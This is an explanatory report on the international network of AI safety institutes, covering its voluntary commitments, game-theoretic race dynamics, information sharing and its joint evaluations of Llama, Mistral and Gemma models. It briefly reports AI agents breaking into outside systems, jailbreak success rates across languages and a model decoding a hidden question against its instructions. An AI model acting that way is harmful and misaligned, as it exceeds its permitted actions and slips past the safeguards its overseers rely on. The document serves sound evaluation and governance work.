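# The proposed international AI safety network: what voluntary scientific cooperation can and cannot achieve

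## What safety institutes do, and what a non-binding agreement can change

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, and since 2024 some of the institutes have run an international network to compare testing methods. Membership is voluntary, and the network has no authority over the companies that build the models.

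Governments, scientists and AI companies debated whether that is enough in autumn 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into outside systems. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They and their co-signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. About 400 scientists called for a body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Others want less international oversight. OpenAI, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, proposed shared standards under American leadership, and President Trump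 said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Most of these parties want more shared technical work, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to require it. The answer depends partly on which of the tasks they have in mind need legal power, and on what a developer could gain by ignoring a promise.

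### The basic terms

People define frontier AI in two ways. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mainly meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day; *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the wording. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from the research organisation GovAI, instead counts models that could have capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Once better models overtake a model, it is no longer frontier AI under the Bletchley definition, though it can still do as much harm as before. GovAI's definition still includes it, but requires someone to judge how dangerous it could be. For now, both definitions cover much the same small set, the newest large models from a few companies such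 as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the simpler one (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is enough for comparing institutions.

The British, American and Japanese institutes form what Araujo and colleagues call the first wave. All three were part of government, focused on the safety of advanced models, relied on technical staff and had no regulatory powers. In October 2024, Britain's institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's planned to use tests that other institutes had developed. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory powers was partly an advantage, because a small expert body without them avoids a good deal of bureaucracy and political fighting. The European Union's AI Office runs evaluations much as an institute does, but it also regulates the EU's AI market and can enforce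 the rules.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might give a model a program with a known flaw and record whether the model finds and exploits the flaw. Britain's institute began with four questions: whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that are hard for people to control, and whether users could bypass their safeguards with prompts.

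Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets an outside body run such tests before release, for example by giving an institute's staff three weeks with the finished model. If evaluators find a flaw at this stage, the developer can delay the release. After release, the public already has the model, and if the company has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it. Evaluators also learn more if they can test the model with its safeguards switched off than if they only get the same chat window as a customer.

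The institutes cannot demand this access, but Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes' place in government probably helped them to negotiate it, because companies that refuse risk tougher enforcement later. They do not demonstrate this, but if they are right, some voluntary access depends on companies continuing to expect a law that does not yet exist.

A non-binding agreement creates no legal duty to comply. Nine governments and nine companies signed one, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, on 9 November 2026. The developers among them committed to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also committed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives signatories wide discretion. The declaration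 sets no deadlines or penalties. A company that signed it and then released a model with no outside test might lose some reputation and some customers, but it would face legal consequences only if an existing statute required the test.

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but their text mandates nothing. Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that it is not a binding regulation and does not create an agency or set a threshold at which anyone would have to intervene.

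### Four functions, and one model release

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight things that international bodies might do about advanced AI, from safety research to control over inputs such as computer chips. For the purposes of the 2026 dispute most of the list folds into four functions:

- assessing evidence, which takes in both research on risks and the work of getting experts to agree about them;
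- building capacity, which means giving governments and researchers the skills, tools, computing power and access they need to understand and test AI;
- setting standards for how developers should build, test and release models;
- overseeing developers, which means having the authority to demand information or tests from them and to impose consequences on the result.

The four do not include jointly building frontier models. In 2023, Ho and colleagues identified international efforts to build consensus and set standards, but very little oversight or certification.

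Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks that is far better at breaking into computer systems than its predecessor. An institute might test the model on twenty practice systems and find that it gets into fourteen, where the older model got into five. Other scientists would then judge how strong this evidence is, given that practice systems have no defenders watching them. This work requires staff, computing power and a copy of the model, but no legal authority as long as the company agrees. If the company refuses, the institute can wait and test the public version as any customer could, but it will have lost the six weeks and probably the chance to test the model with its safeguards off.

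A country with no frontier developer may want to know whether its own hospitals and power stations could withstand the model. To find out, it needs someone to lend it testing software, train its engineers and pay for the computing. Britain's institute gave some of this help to everyone when it released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, as open-source software. Such capacity building takes money and patience but doesn't require any power over the company.

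If a second institute repeats the test and gets a lower score, nine out of twenty, the model may have been weaker or the team may have allowed it fewer attempts. A standard would fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the result that counts as dangerous. Anyone may write a standard, but making developers follow it takes a law or a customer big enough to demand it. OpenAI wants standards without that compulsion. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company proposed common measurements and common severity levels for incidents, and said that these would not automatically create licensing, compulsory review before release or a need for approval.

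Oversight means being able to act without the company's agreement. An overseer could require the company to hand over the model and its internal test records, and could delay the release until the safeguards improved. These steps need legal authority. An international body would have to get that authority from states by treaty, or else leave enforcement to national regulators and supply them with findings. A company can agree by contract to be audited, but it can usually let the contract lapse.

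Capacity building and oversight are easily confused, since both may involve outsiders testing a company's model. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, worries that too few institutions have the skill to test frontier AI independently, so governments come to depend on the companies they are trying to regulate for the evidence they need. He would build expertise from the bottom up in many connected places. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify machines, and nobody runs the whole. His doubts concern the new central institution in the Finnish and Norwegian text, not compulsion as such, and he calls the part of the text that includes mandatory testing essential.

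Capacity and oversight differ in what happens when a company refuses access to a model. A country may have excellent evaluators with no right to examine an unreleased model, or a regulator that can demand access but has no staff able to assess what it receives. Komaitis's remedy addresses the regulator's problem but does little for the evaluators, because greater skill does not oblige a company to grant access, although a company may be more willing to admit evaluators whose work is useful to it.

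### When a promise keeps itself

Some agreements need no enforcement, and a small example from game theory shows why. Two developers each choose a format, A or B, for reporting their safety tests. If the formats match, customers and governments can compare the results and each developer gets a benefit of 3. If they differ, each gets 1. (The numbers are invented. In each cell the row developer's benefit comes first.)

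| | Other uses format A | Other uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses format A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Uses format B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Once the two developers have agreed on format A, one that switches to B alone falls from 3 to 1, so neither has a reason to switch and nobody needs to enforce the agreement. They only needed a way to settle on one format, which a meeting of technical experts can provide. Internet standards work largely like this, because an operator who departs from the common protocol mostly cuts himself off. Much of what OpenAI asked for addresses the same kind of problem. The company complained that countries use different evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of an incident, which makes risks hard to compare.

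Developers' interests can conflict even over the choice of a common format. If format A would expose a weakness in one developer's safeguards and format B would hide it, that developer may prefer B, or no common format at all. Negotiating the format then becomes a negotiation over what each developer has to disclose.

Release dates are a harder case. Suppose two developers each choose whether to delay a new model for thorough testing or rush it out. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it wins the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

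| | Other delays | Other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer does better by rushing whether it expects its rival to delay (4 against 3) or to rush (2 against 1). Both therefore rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by delaying. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in AI it creates a race dilemma. If the two meet only once, a promise to delay does not help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise expects to get 4 by breaking its own. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, attributes to OpenAI the argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

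A penalty of size $p$ on rushing changes the answer. If the rival delays, rushing now brings $4-p$, against 3 for delay. If the rival rushes, rushing brings $2-p$, against 1 for delay. When $p$ is greater than 1, delay is therefore better whatever the rival does. States could impose such a penalty without an international agency. LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The penalty would then be the lost sales. But this too needs legal authority, which each state would use over its own market, and it works only if the excluded sales are worth more to the developer than the head start.

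### Repetition and the chance of getting caught

Developers release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason to keep a promise. Suppose each keeps delaying until somebody detects a breach, after which both rush in every later round. Let $d$ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one, and let $q$ be the chance that others detect a breach.

Rushing once gains the developer 1 today, because it gets 4 in place of 3. With probability $q$ it then loses 1 in every round afterwards, because it gets 2 in place of 3. In today's terms that stream of losses is worth $d+d^2+d^3+\dots$, which adds up to $d/(1-d)$. Delay therefore holds only if

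$$q\cdot\frac{d}{1-d}\ \ge\ 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If detection is certain ($q=1$), a weight of 0.5 is enough. If others would notice only one breach in four ($q=0.25$), the weight must be at least 0.8, and at one in ten it must be at least about 0.91. As $q$ approaches zero, no realistic degree of patience is enough. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to rush in every round until somebody catches it.

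The weight $d$ depends on both a developer's patience and how likely it thinks a next round is. If a developer sees an even chance that the coming model will decide the whole contest, its $d$ is at most 0.5, and it will keep its commitment only if a violation is certain to be detected.

An institute with no powers can still matter a good deal here, because it can raise $q$. If its staff test a released model and publish the finding that a promised safeguard is missing, rivals learn of a breach they might never have noticed. How much the staff can reveal depends on their access. Release dates are public, but outsiders cannot easily tell which tests a company ran before a release, or what its staff were doing with the model during that time.

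Legal powers also depend on detection. If a regulator catches only a quarter of breaches, the expected cost of a fine is a quarter of its amount, so the fine must be more than four times the gain from a breach to deter it. A regulator that cannot test models therefore has less power in practice than the law gives it.

### What two players and four numbers leave out

The AI race involves more than two developers. If five developers each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, independently, the chance that all five keep it is about 59 per cent, and a threat to end cooperation permanently after a single breach starts to look harsh and hard to believe. Developers also do not all make the same promises. Google and Meta signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures in September 2026, according to Report, but neither appears in the list of signatories to the Paris Declaration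 published on Government.nl.

Developers also start from unequal positions. One that is a year ahead can test for two months and still release first, so it loses little by waiting. One that is behind may never get a better chance to catch up than when the leader pauses. If the payoff from rushing alone were 5 for such a developer, a penalty would have to exceed 2 to stop it. Even if rushing were certain to be detected, the weight the developer must place on future payoffs for cooperation to hold would rise from one half to two thirds.

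The size of the danger is also uncertain, and the model probably understates what scientific work can do about that. The payoffs are what developers expect to get, and evidence can change those expectations. Suppose good evaluations persuade both companies that an untested release could cause a disaster that ruins the company responsible, so that each now values rushing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Delaying (3) is then better than rushing (2.5) if the rival delays, though rushing (2) is still better than delaying (1) if the rival rushes. The race has become a coordination problem, in which mutual delay holds as long as each company trusts the other to delay. An assessment can bring about this change without any power to compel, but it may fail if the evidence is thin or a company interprets it differently.

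States compete over AI as firms do, so a government that can penalize its own developers may hesitate if it thinks a rival state's developers will gain. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the geopolitical benefits of rapid AI development may leave states disinclined to regulate it adequately. The United States and China have explored the kinds of cooperation best suited to a voluntary agreement. VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) that their officials planned to use talks in November 2026 to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share test methods. An emergency channel for serious incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet operating. Both countries gain from a working warning system, but neither has as clear an interest in being the first to slow its own developers.

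### Five questions for any voluntary arrangement

A network of institutes can do only what its members' staff do, while a declaration by heads of government may have no staff to carry it out.

A safety institute's ability to detect a breach depends on its access. An evaluator with the public version of a model, a few days and no company records is much less likely to notice a breach than one who works inside the company for months.

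Safety institutes may produce a test result on a named model, a shared method, a report on the state of the science, or only a communiqué.

It is hardest to establish what developers changed in response to outside tests, because a company that delays a release or repairs a safeguard after a test might have done so anyway. The best evidence is a specific change that the company or the evaluators trace to a specific finding. A signed pledge is much weaker evidence, and a statement of support is weaker still.

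In a coordination problem, refusing to follow a non-binding agreement hurts the refuser, because nobody can compare its results with anyone else's. In a race, a developer that refuses keeps its head start unless a regulator or large customer penalizes it, or its rivals respond by no longer cooperating.

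## The international network of AI safety institutes

Governments proposed the network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had AI safety institutes by then, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

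The leaders signed up to a "shared ambition" to develop a network, and to a list of steps that they "may" take. They might exchange information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and create evaluations and data sets together. A UK government press release that day made the agreement sound firmer, saying it had committed nations to work together to launch a network.

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed there but did not join as separate members, though both belong to the EU.

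In December 2025, in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), narrowed its work to measurement and evaluation, and made Britain its coordinator. The same ten members appear in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July 2026.

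### What the members undertook

The founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its *Mission Statement* (2024), is about a page long. In it, the members describe the Network as a forum and name four areas of work as a first step.

| Area | What the members plan to do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with other scientists, and share the most relevant results | "as appropriate" |
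| Testing | Work towards common best practices; this "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations | "as appropriate" |
| Guidance | Help members to approach questions such as the interpretation of tests in the same way | "where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development | "where appropriate" |

The members say only that they "plan", "intend" and "hope" to cooperate, in line with their national mandates, so a member could share nothing for a year without breaking any commitment.

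No clause applies directly to developers. The members do not ask companies for access to models, internal test records or notice of a release. They hope to support the adoption of common principles and best practices, but they do not say who should adopt them. The Network could therefore influence a company only if the company chose to follow the guidance or a national authority used its own powers to make it comply.

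The institutes also planned to do less than the leaders had suggested in Seoul. The Seoul statement listed sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents among the possible steps. In San Francisco, the members wrote only about sharing research and test results, perhaps because that was the work they had staff for. Because they left out incidents, the Network had no role under its founding text in collecting or passing on reports when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

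### Rules and money

Neither founding text provides for a budget, a secretariat, a voting rule, or a procedure for admitting or expelling members. The role of coordinator fills part of this gap. In a February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI said that as coordinator in 2026 it would lead the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. It did not say whether the role would rotate, whether other members would contribute money, or whether the coordinator could settle a disagreement.

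The members seem to work by consensus. The same post separates the points they agreed on, such as that evaluators should state their objectives before they start, from open questions, such as how flexible a template for test reports should be. Under consensus, one member can probably keep a point out of the joint guidance but cannot stop the others from publishing alone. Singapore, Canada and France have each published a paper on one of the open questions.

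Members' resources still differ greatly. The American institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 news story. The British budget would therefore be roughly $80 million. The network has no staff of its own and depends on whichever member can spare people to write drafts and run tests, so it makes sense that the coordinator is British.

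### Different kinds of institute

The British institute is a technical tester, whose own evaluators examine models with the developers' consent.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the institute to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The institute also evaluates advanced models, but under its mandate, companies are largely partners in writing standards.

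The legal powers of the EU's AI Office affect even technical questions of method. Both the Network and the EU want evaluations to be valid, which means they measure what they claim to measure and their results hold outside the test. The Network offers this as advice to evaluators, while the EU includes it in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the law. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance document, notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

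Most of the other members work through research bodies that already existed. Singapore gave the task to a university research centre, South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics research institute, and Canada does much of its research through its National Research Council and a research charity. France's institute coordinates existing public bodies. Like Japan's institute, which uses borrowed tests, these bodies can contribute a good deal to a method without testing an unreleased model themselves.

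This mix of institutions suits work on methods, because a regulator, a standards agency and a university can all score a test the same way. It is much less suited to joint decisions about a model. If all ten members agreed that a model was too dangerous to release, the AI Office could consider legal action in the EU's market, while most of the others could only tell the developer and their own governments.

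### What the members can tell each other

Institutes can easily share test software, methods and results on released models, since other members could usually get the same information themselves. Findings about unreleased models are more useful but much harder to share.

Suppose British evaluators find a prompt that gets round an unreleased model's safeguards on biological weapons. The company lent them the model, presumably on conditions about who may see the results. The evaluators can only advise the company, but the AI Office can act against it. The company knows this, and may lend the evaluators less next time if they tell the AI Office what they found. One member's legal powers can thus reduce what another member learns through voluntary cooperation. The effect may be small for a company that sells in Europe and has to answer to the AI Office anyway, but it gives the British institute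 a reason to be careful about what it shares.

The AI Office faces a different obstacle to sharing information. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets that it obtains through its legal powers. The Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, but the British and American institutes are not regulators.

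Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyber-attack can help an attacker, and a published list of test questions may end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score better than it should. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about the purpose and method of a test, while evaluators hold back hazardous data and the tricks that defeat safeguards, as UK AISI reported in July. Even sharing such material only among members carries a risk. If each of ten holders had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a test set in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. (The 2 per cent is invented.)

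Governments can also classify a finding on national security grounds. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the Trump administration was moving to treat model safety as a national security matter, with more secrecy and executive discretion. Classified findings can go only to states with suitable security arrangements. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The most sensitive exchanges therefore probably happen between two or three institutes, if they happen at all. Separate agreements for all 45 pairs of members would be a lot of work for institutes with a dozen staff.

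The members have not settled any of this. In February 2026, UK AISI still listed what evaluators should share as an open question. Until they do, an institute might never share a finding, in which case nobody elsewhere can use it to notice a broken promise.

### Why the members dropped "safety"

The members' official explanation for the new name is bland. The name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's press release after the San Diego meeting. The regulatory news service MLex used the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

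The 2026 guidance can be read as a retreat from the members' aims in 2024, when they wanted to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing harm. In the guidance, NAAIMES presents shared methods mainly as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption". Trust and adoption are reasonable aims, but an institute that pursues them has less reason to look for failures that would put customers off. The guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards and of a model's tendency to misbehave, though the members wrote that they might cover such subjects later.

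The other reading is that the narrower focus kept the United States in the Network. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as "pivoting away from 'safety'". About six months after Lutnick gave the centre its new task, it hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later NIST said that the centre took part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It added that the points of consensus reflected much of the centre's own work. American officials could defend such a network to their own administration far more easily than one devoted to safety.

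The evidence for this second reading is the timing and the American government's account of its own motives. The British press release does not give American pressure as a reason. The two readings are compatible, since the members may have given up part of their purpose to keep the United States, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Network. They lost little that they had promised, because they had never committed to reducing any particular risk. But an institute that wants to study, say, whether models deceive their users can no longer cite the Network's name as a reason to do it there.

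### The United States in late 2026

The United States was still listed as a member in July 2026, so if the aim was to keep the Americans in, it had been met at least formally up to then. But the American institute was struggling. According to AP, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was still running the institute as acting director.

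The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By October it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably followed from an order Trump signed in September, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

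At the same time, the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to AP. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

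Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. For the Network, the end of publication probably matters more than who the centre reports to. If American evaluators neither publish a result nor share it privately, the Japanese and British institutes cannot check their own results against it. The members have agreed to share results "as appropriate", which leaves that decision to the American government.

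### Whether China should take part

No Chinese body belongs to the Network. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul statement. In early 2025, several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a rough counterpart to the safety institutes, so China now has a body that could join.

The United States wants the Network to counter authoritarian influence, so it is unlikely to welcome China as a member. There are also security reasons to keep China out. A good set of cyber tests shows which attacks a government worries about, and the results show which models can carry them out. Members might reasonably refuse to discuss either with a rival state present, and the existing ten would speak less openly with each other. A mistaken admission would also be hard to undo, because the Network has no procedure for expelling a member.

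One argument for including China is that it has developers of advanced models, and agreement on test methods is more useful when it covers more developers. Shared methods could also ease the race between American and Chinese companies. If an American company suspects its Chinese rivals of skipping tests, a Chinese test report would reassure it only if it understood and trusted the method.

The Chinese government objects to exclusive international groups in general. In November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported. She was answering a question about an American-led declaration on AI supply chains and did not mention the Network. But six of the Network's ten members had signed that declaration, so Chinese officials could easily see the two groups as one bloc.

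US officials weakened the case for excluding China completely by planning, in the same month, to discuss sharing test methods with it directly. If some methods are safe to share in a bilateral meeting, they are probably safe to share in a larger one. However, the United States has more control in bilateral talks, where it can choose what to offer and stop when it likes. The argument also does not extend to unpublished results.

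The Network publishes its guidance, so Chinese evaluators can already read it. Membership would also let them help draft it and join the private exchanges, which carry most of the security risk. The members could instead invite Chinese scientists to help write methods and run joint tests on open-weight models, without sharing anything about unreleased systems. That would secure much of the benefit of a common format at fairly low risk. The US government might still find this unacceptable. If it left the Network as a result, the members would have a link to China's developers but none to the government of the country where OpenAI and Anthropic build their models.

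## The network's joint tests and its guidance on testing

The Network's members have published three joint tests, starting with a pilot presented at the launch in San Francisco. They mainly wanted to learn whether institutes in different countries could test the same model and get the same result. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted the pilot among the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes.

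### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes something up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate good models, but easy tests were enough for a practice exercise.

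The scores below come from *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the pilot. The F1 score for reading combines precision (how much of the model's answer was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave).

| Institute | Arithmetic (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
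| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The arithmetic scores are odder, because the three teams thought they were using the same method. Each showed the model eight solved problems before every question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight problems, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points.

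An invented problem shows how this can happen. A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 130 rolls. How many are left? The model writes that 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 130 = 50, so 50 rolls remain out of the original 180. That is correct, but a scoring program has to find the answer in the text. A program that takes the last number records 180 and marks the answer wrong, while one that takes the number after "so" records 50 and marks it right. Evaluators also limit the length of a reply, which they count in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the limit is too low, the reply breaks off at "180 −", before the model gives its answer.

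The institutes traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted answers and how long a reply they allowed. They could not have found these differences from the scores alone, so they exchanged code and output logs and read the model's replies together. After they corrected the settings and scored again, Singapore's result rose to 96.2, within 0.2 points of the American one. Faults in the test had therefore caused about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes in the first Singaporean result (6.3 points out of 10.1).

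The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The published margins match one standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.8$ points, and the gap is about twice that, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The British team seems to have used different solved problems, which may explain the gap. A gap this small would hardly matter for judging whether the model can do school arithmetic, but it would matter a good deal for ranking two models a point apart.

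The reading scores differed because the three teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways, not because of a comparable bug. They wanted to see how much prompting would change the result. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one. Both scores are correct, but the British one measures what the model does with little help, while the American one measures what it can do when someone works to get better results. The American kind of score is usually more relevant for dangerous abilities, since a determined attacker will also put in that work.

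The American institute ran the language benchmark alone. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples only in English, so some of that gap may have come from the test. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and organised the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes released the results of the second exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore and Japan led the main part. The members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), both of which have public weights. They translated 699 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) into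 Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. This produced over 6,000 translations, though some languages got only part of the set.

Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. The Japanese and Australian institutes repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third model then graded each reply as acceptable or not, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Finally, reviewers at the institutes graded the replies in the languages they knew, and their grades overrode the model's.

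Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that, by that standard, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. They did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's replies to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable. In its own analysis, the Japanese institute found that these prompts succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

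These averages hide many translation problems. Translation software kept switching from Cantonese to Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of its output. The Canadian annotator also found that one prompt, about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, tested nothing in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, so its Cantonese score partly measures its behaviour in English. In French, a model told to avoid technical topics such as space travel agreed to decode a hidden question about the moon landing. It passed only because it decoded the question incorrectly, so a poor understanding of a language can make a model look safer than it is.

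### When the grader is also a model

The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 and Mandarin at 10.6. These rates probably combine disagreements over whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements over whether it counted as a refusal. In French, for instance, Vij and colleagues report an overall disagreement rate of 8.3 per cent, but the grader and the humans agreed about acceptability 97 per cent of the time.

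The Japanese institute published the counts behind some of its rates. The counts are more informative, and cover 400 replies from each model to prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Model | Unacceptable according to humans | Of these, caught by the automated grader | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The grader disagreed with the humans about whether a reply was acceptable in only 10 per cent of cases for Model 1 and 5 per cent for Model 2. But it missed half of Model 1's unacceptable replies and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. An institute that relied on it would have reported that Model 1 failed on 10 per cent of prompts, when the humans found that it failed on 20 per cent.

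Across the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The grader accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

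In the Japanese counts, the grader's errors about acceptability were all too lenient, but Kenyan reviewers accepted some Kiswahili replies that the grader had rejected. An evaluator therefore can't apply one fixed correction to every language. The grader also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger with a Western name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected essentially the same ballad in Farsi, in which the hero had an Afghan name. Any comparison of two languages with this grader combines the difference in the model's behaviour with the difference in the grader's bias.

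Human graders are imperfect too. A French and an English annotator reached opposite verdicts on very similar replies about disabling copyright protection. In the Japanese tests, the reviewers could see which model had written a reply and what the automated grader had decided, which may have swayed them towards its verdict. If so, the real disagreement between human and automated graders could be larger than the published figures. A single person annotated all the Farsi replies, and the published results come from one run per language. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in the content of the replies, so up to a fifth may come from the graders.

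Britain led a smaller part of the same exercise, on cyber-attacks. Its institute tested Mistral Large on the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times each in both English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also gave the model 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark, ten times each. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started, and they reported that this saved much of the work they had spent reconciling results after the pilot.

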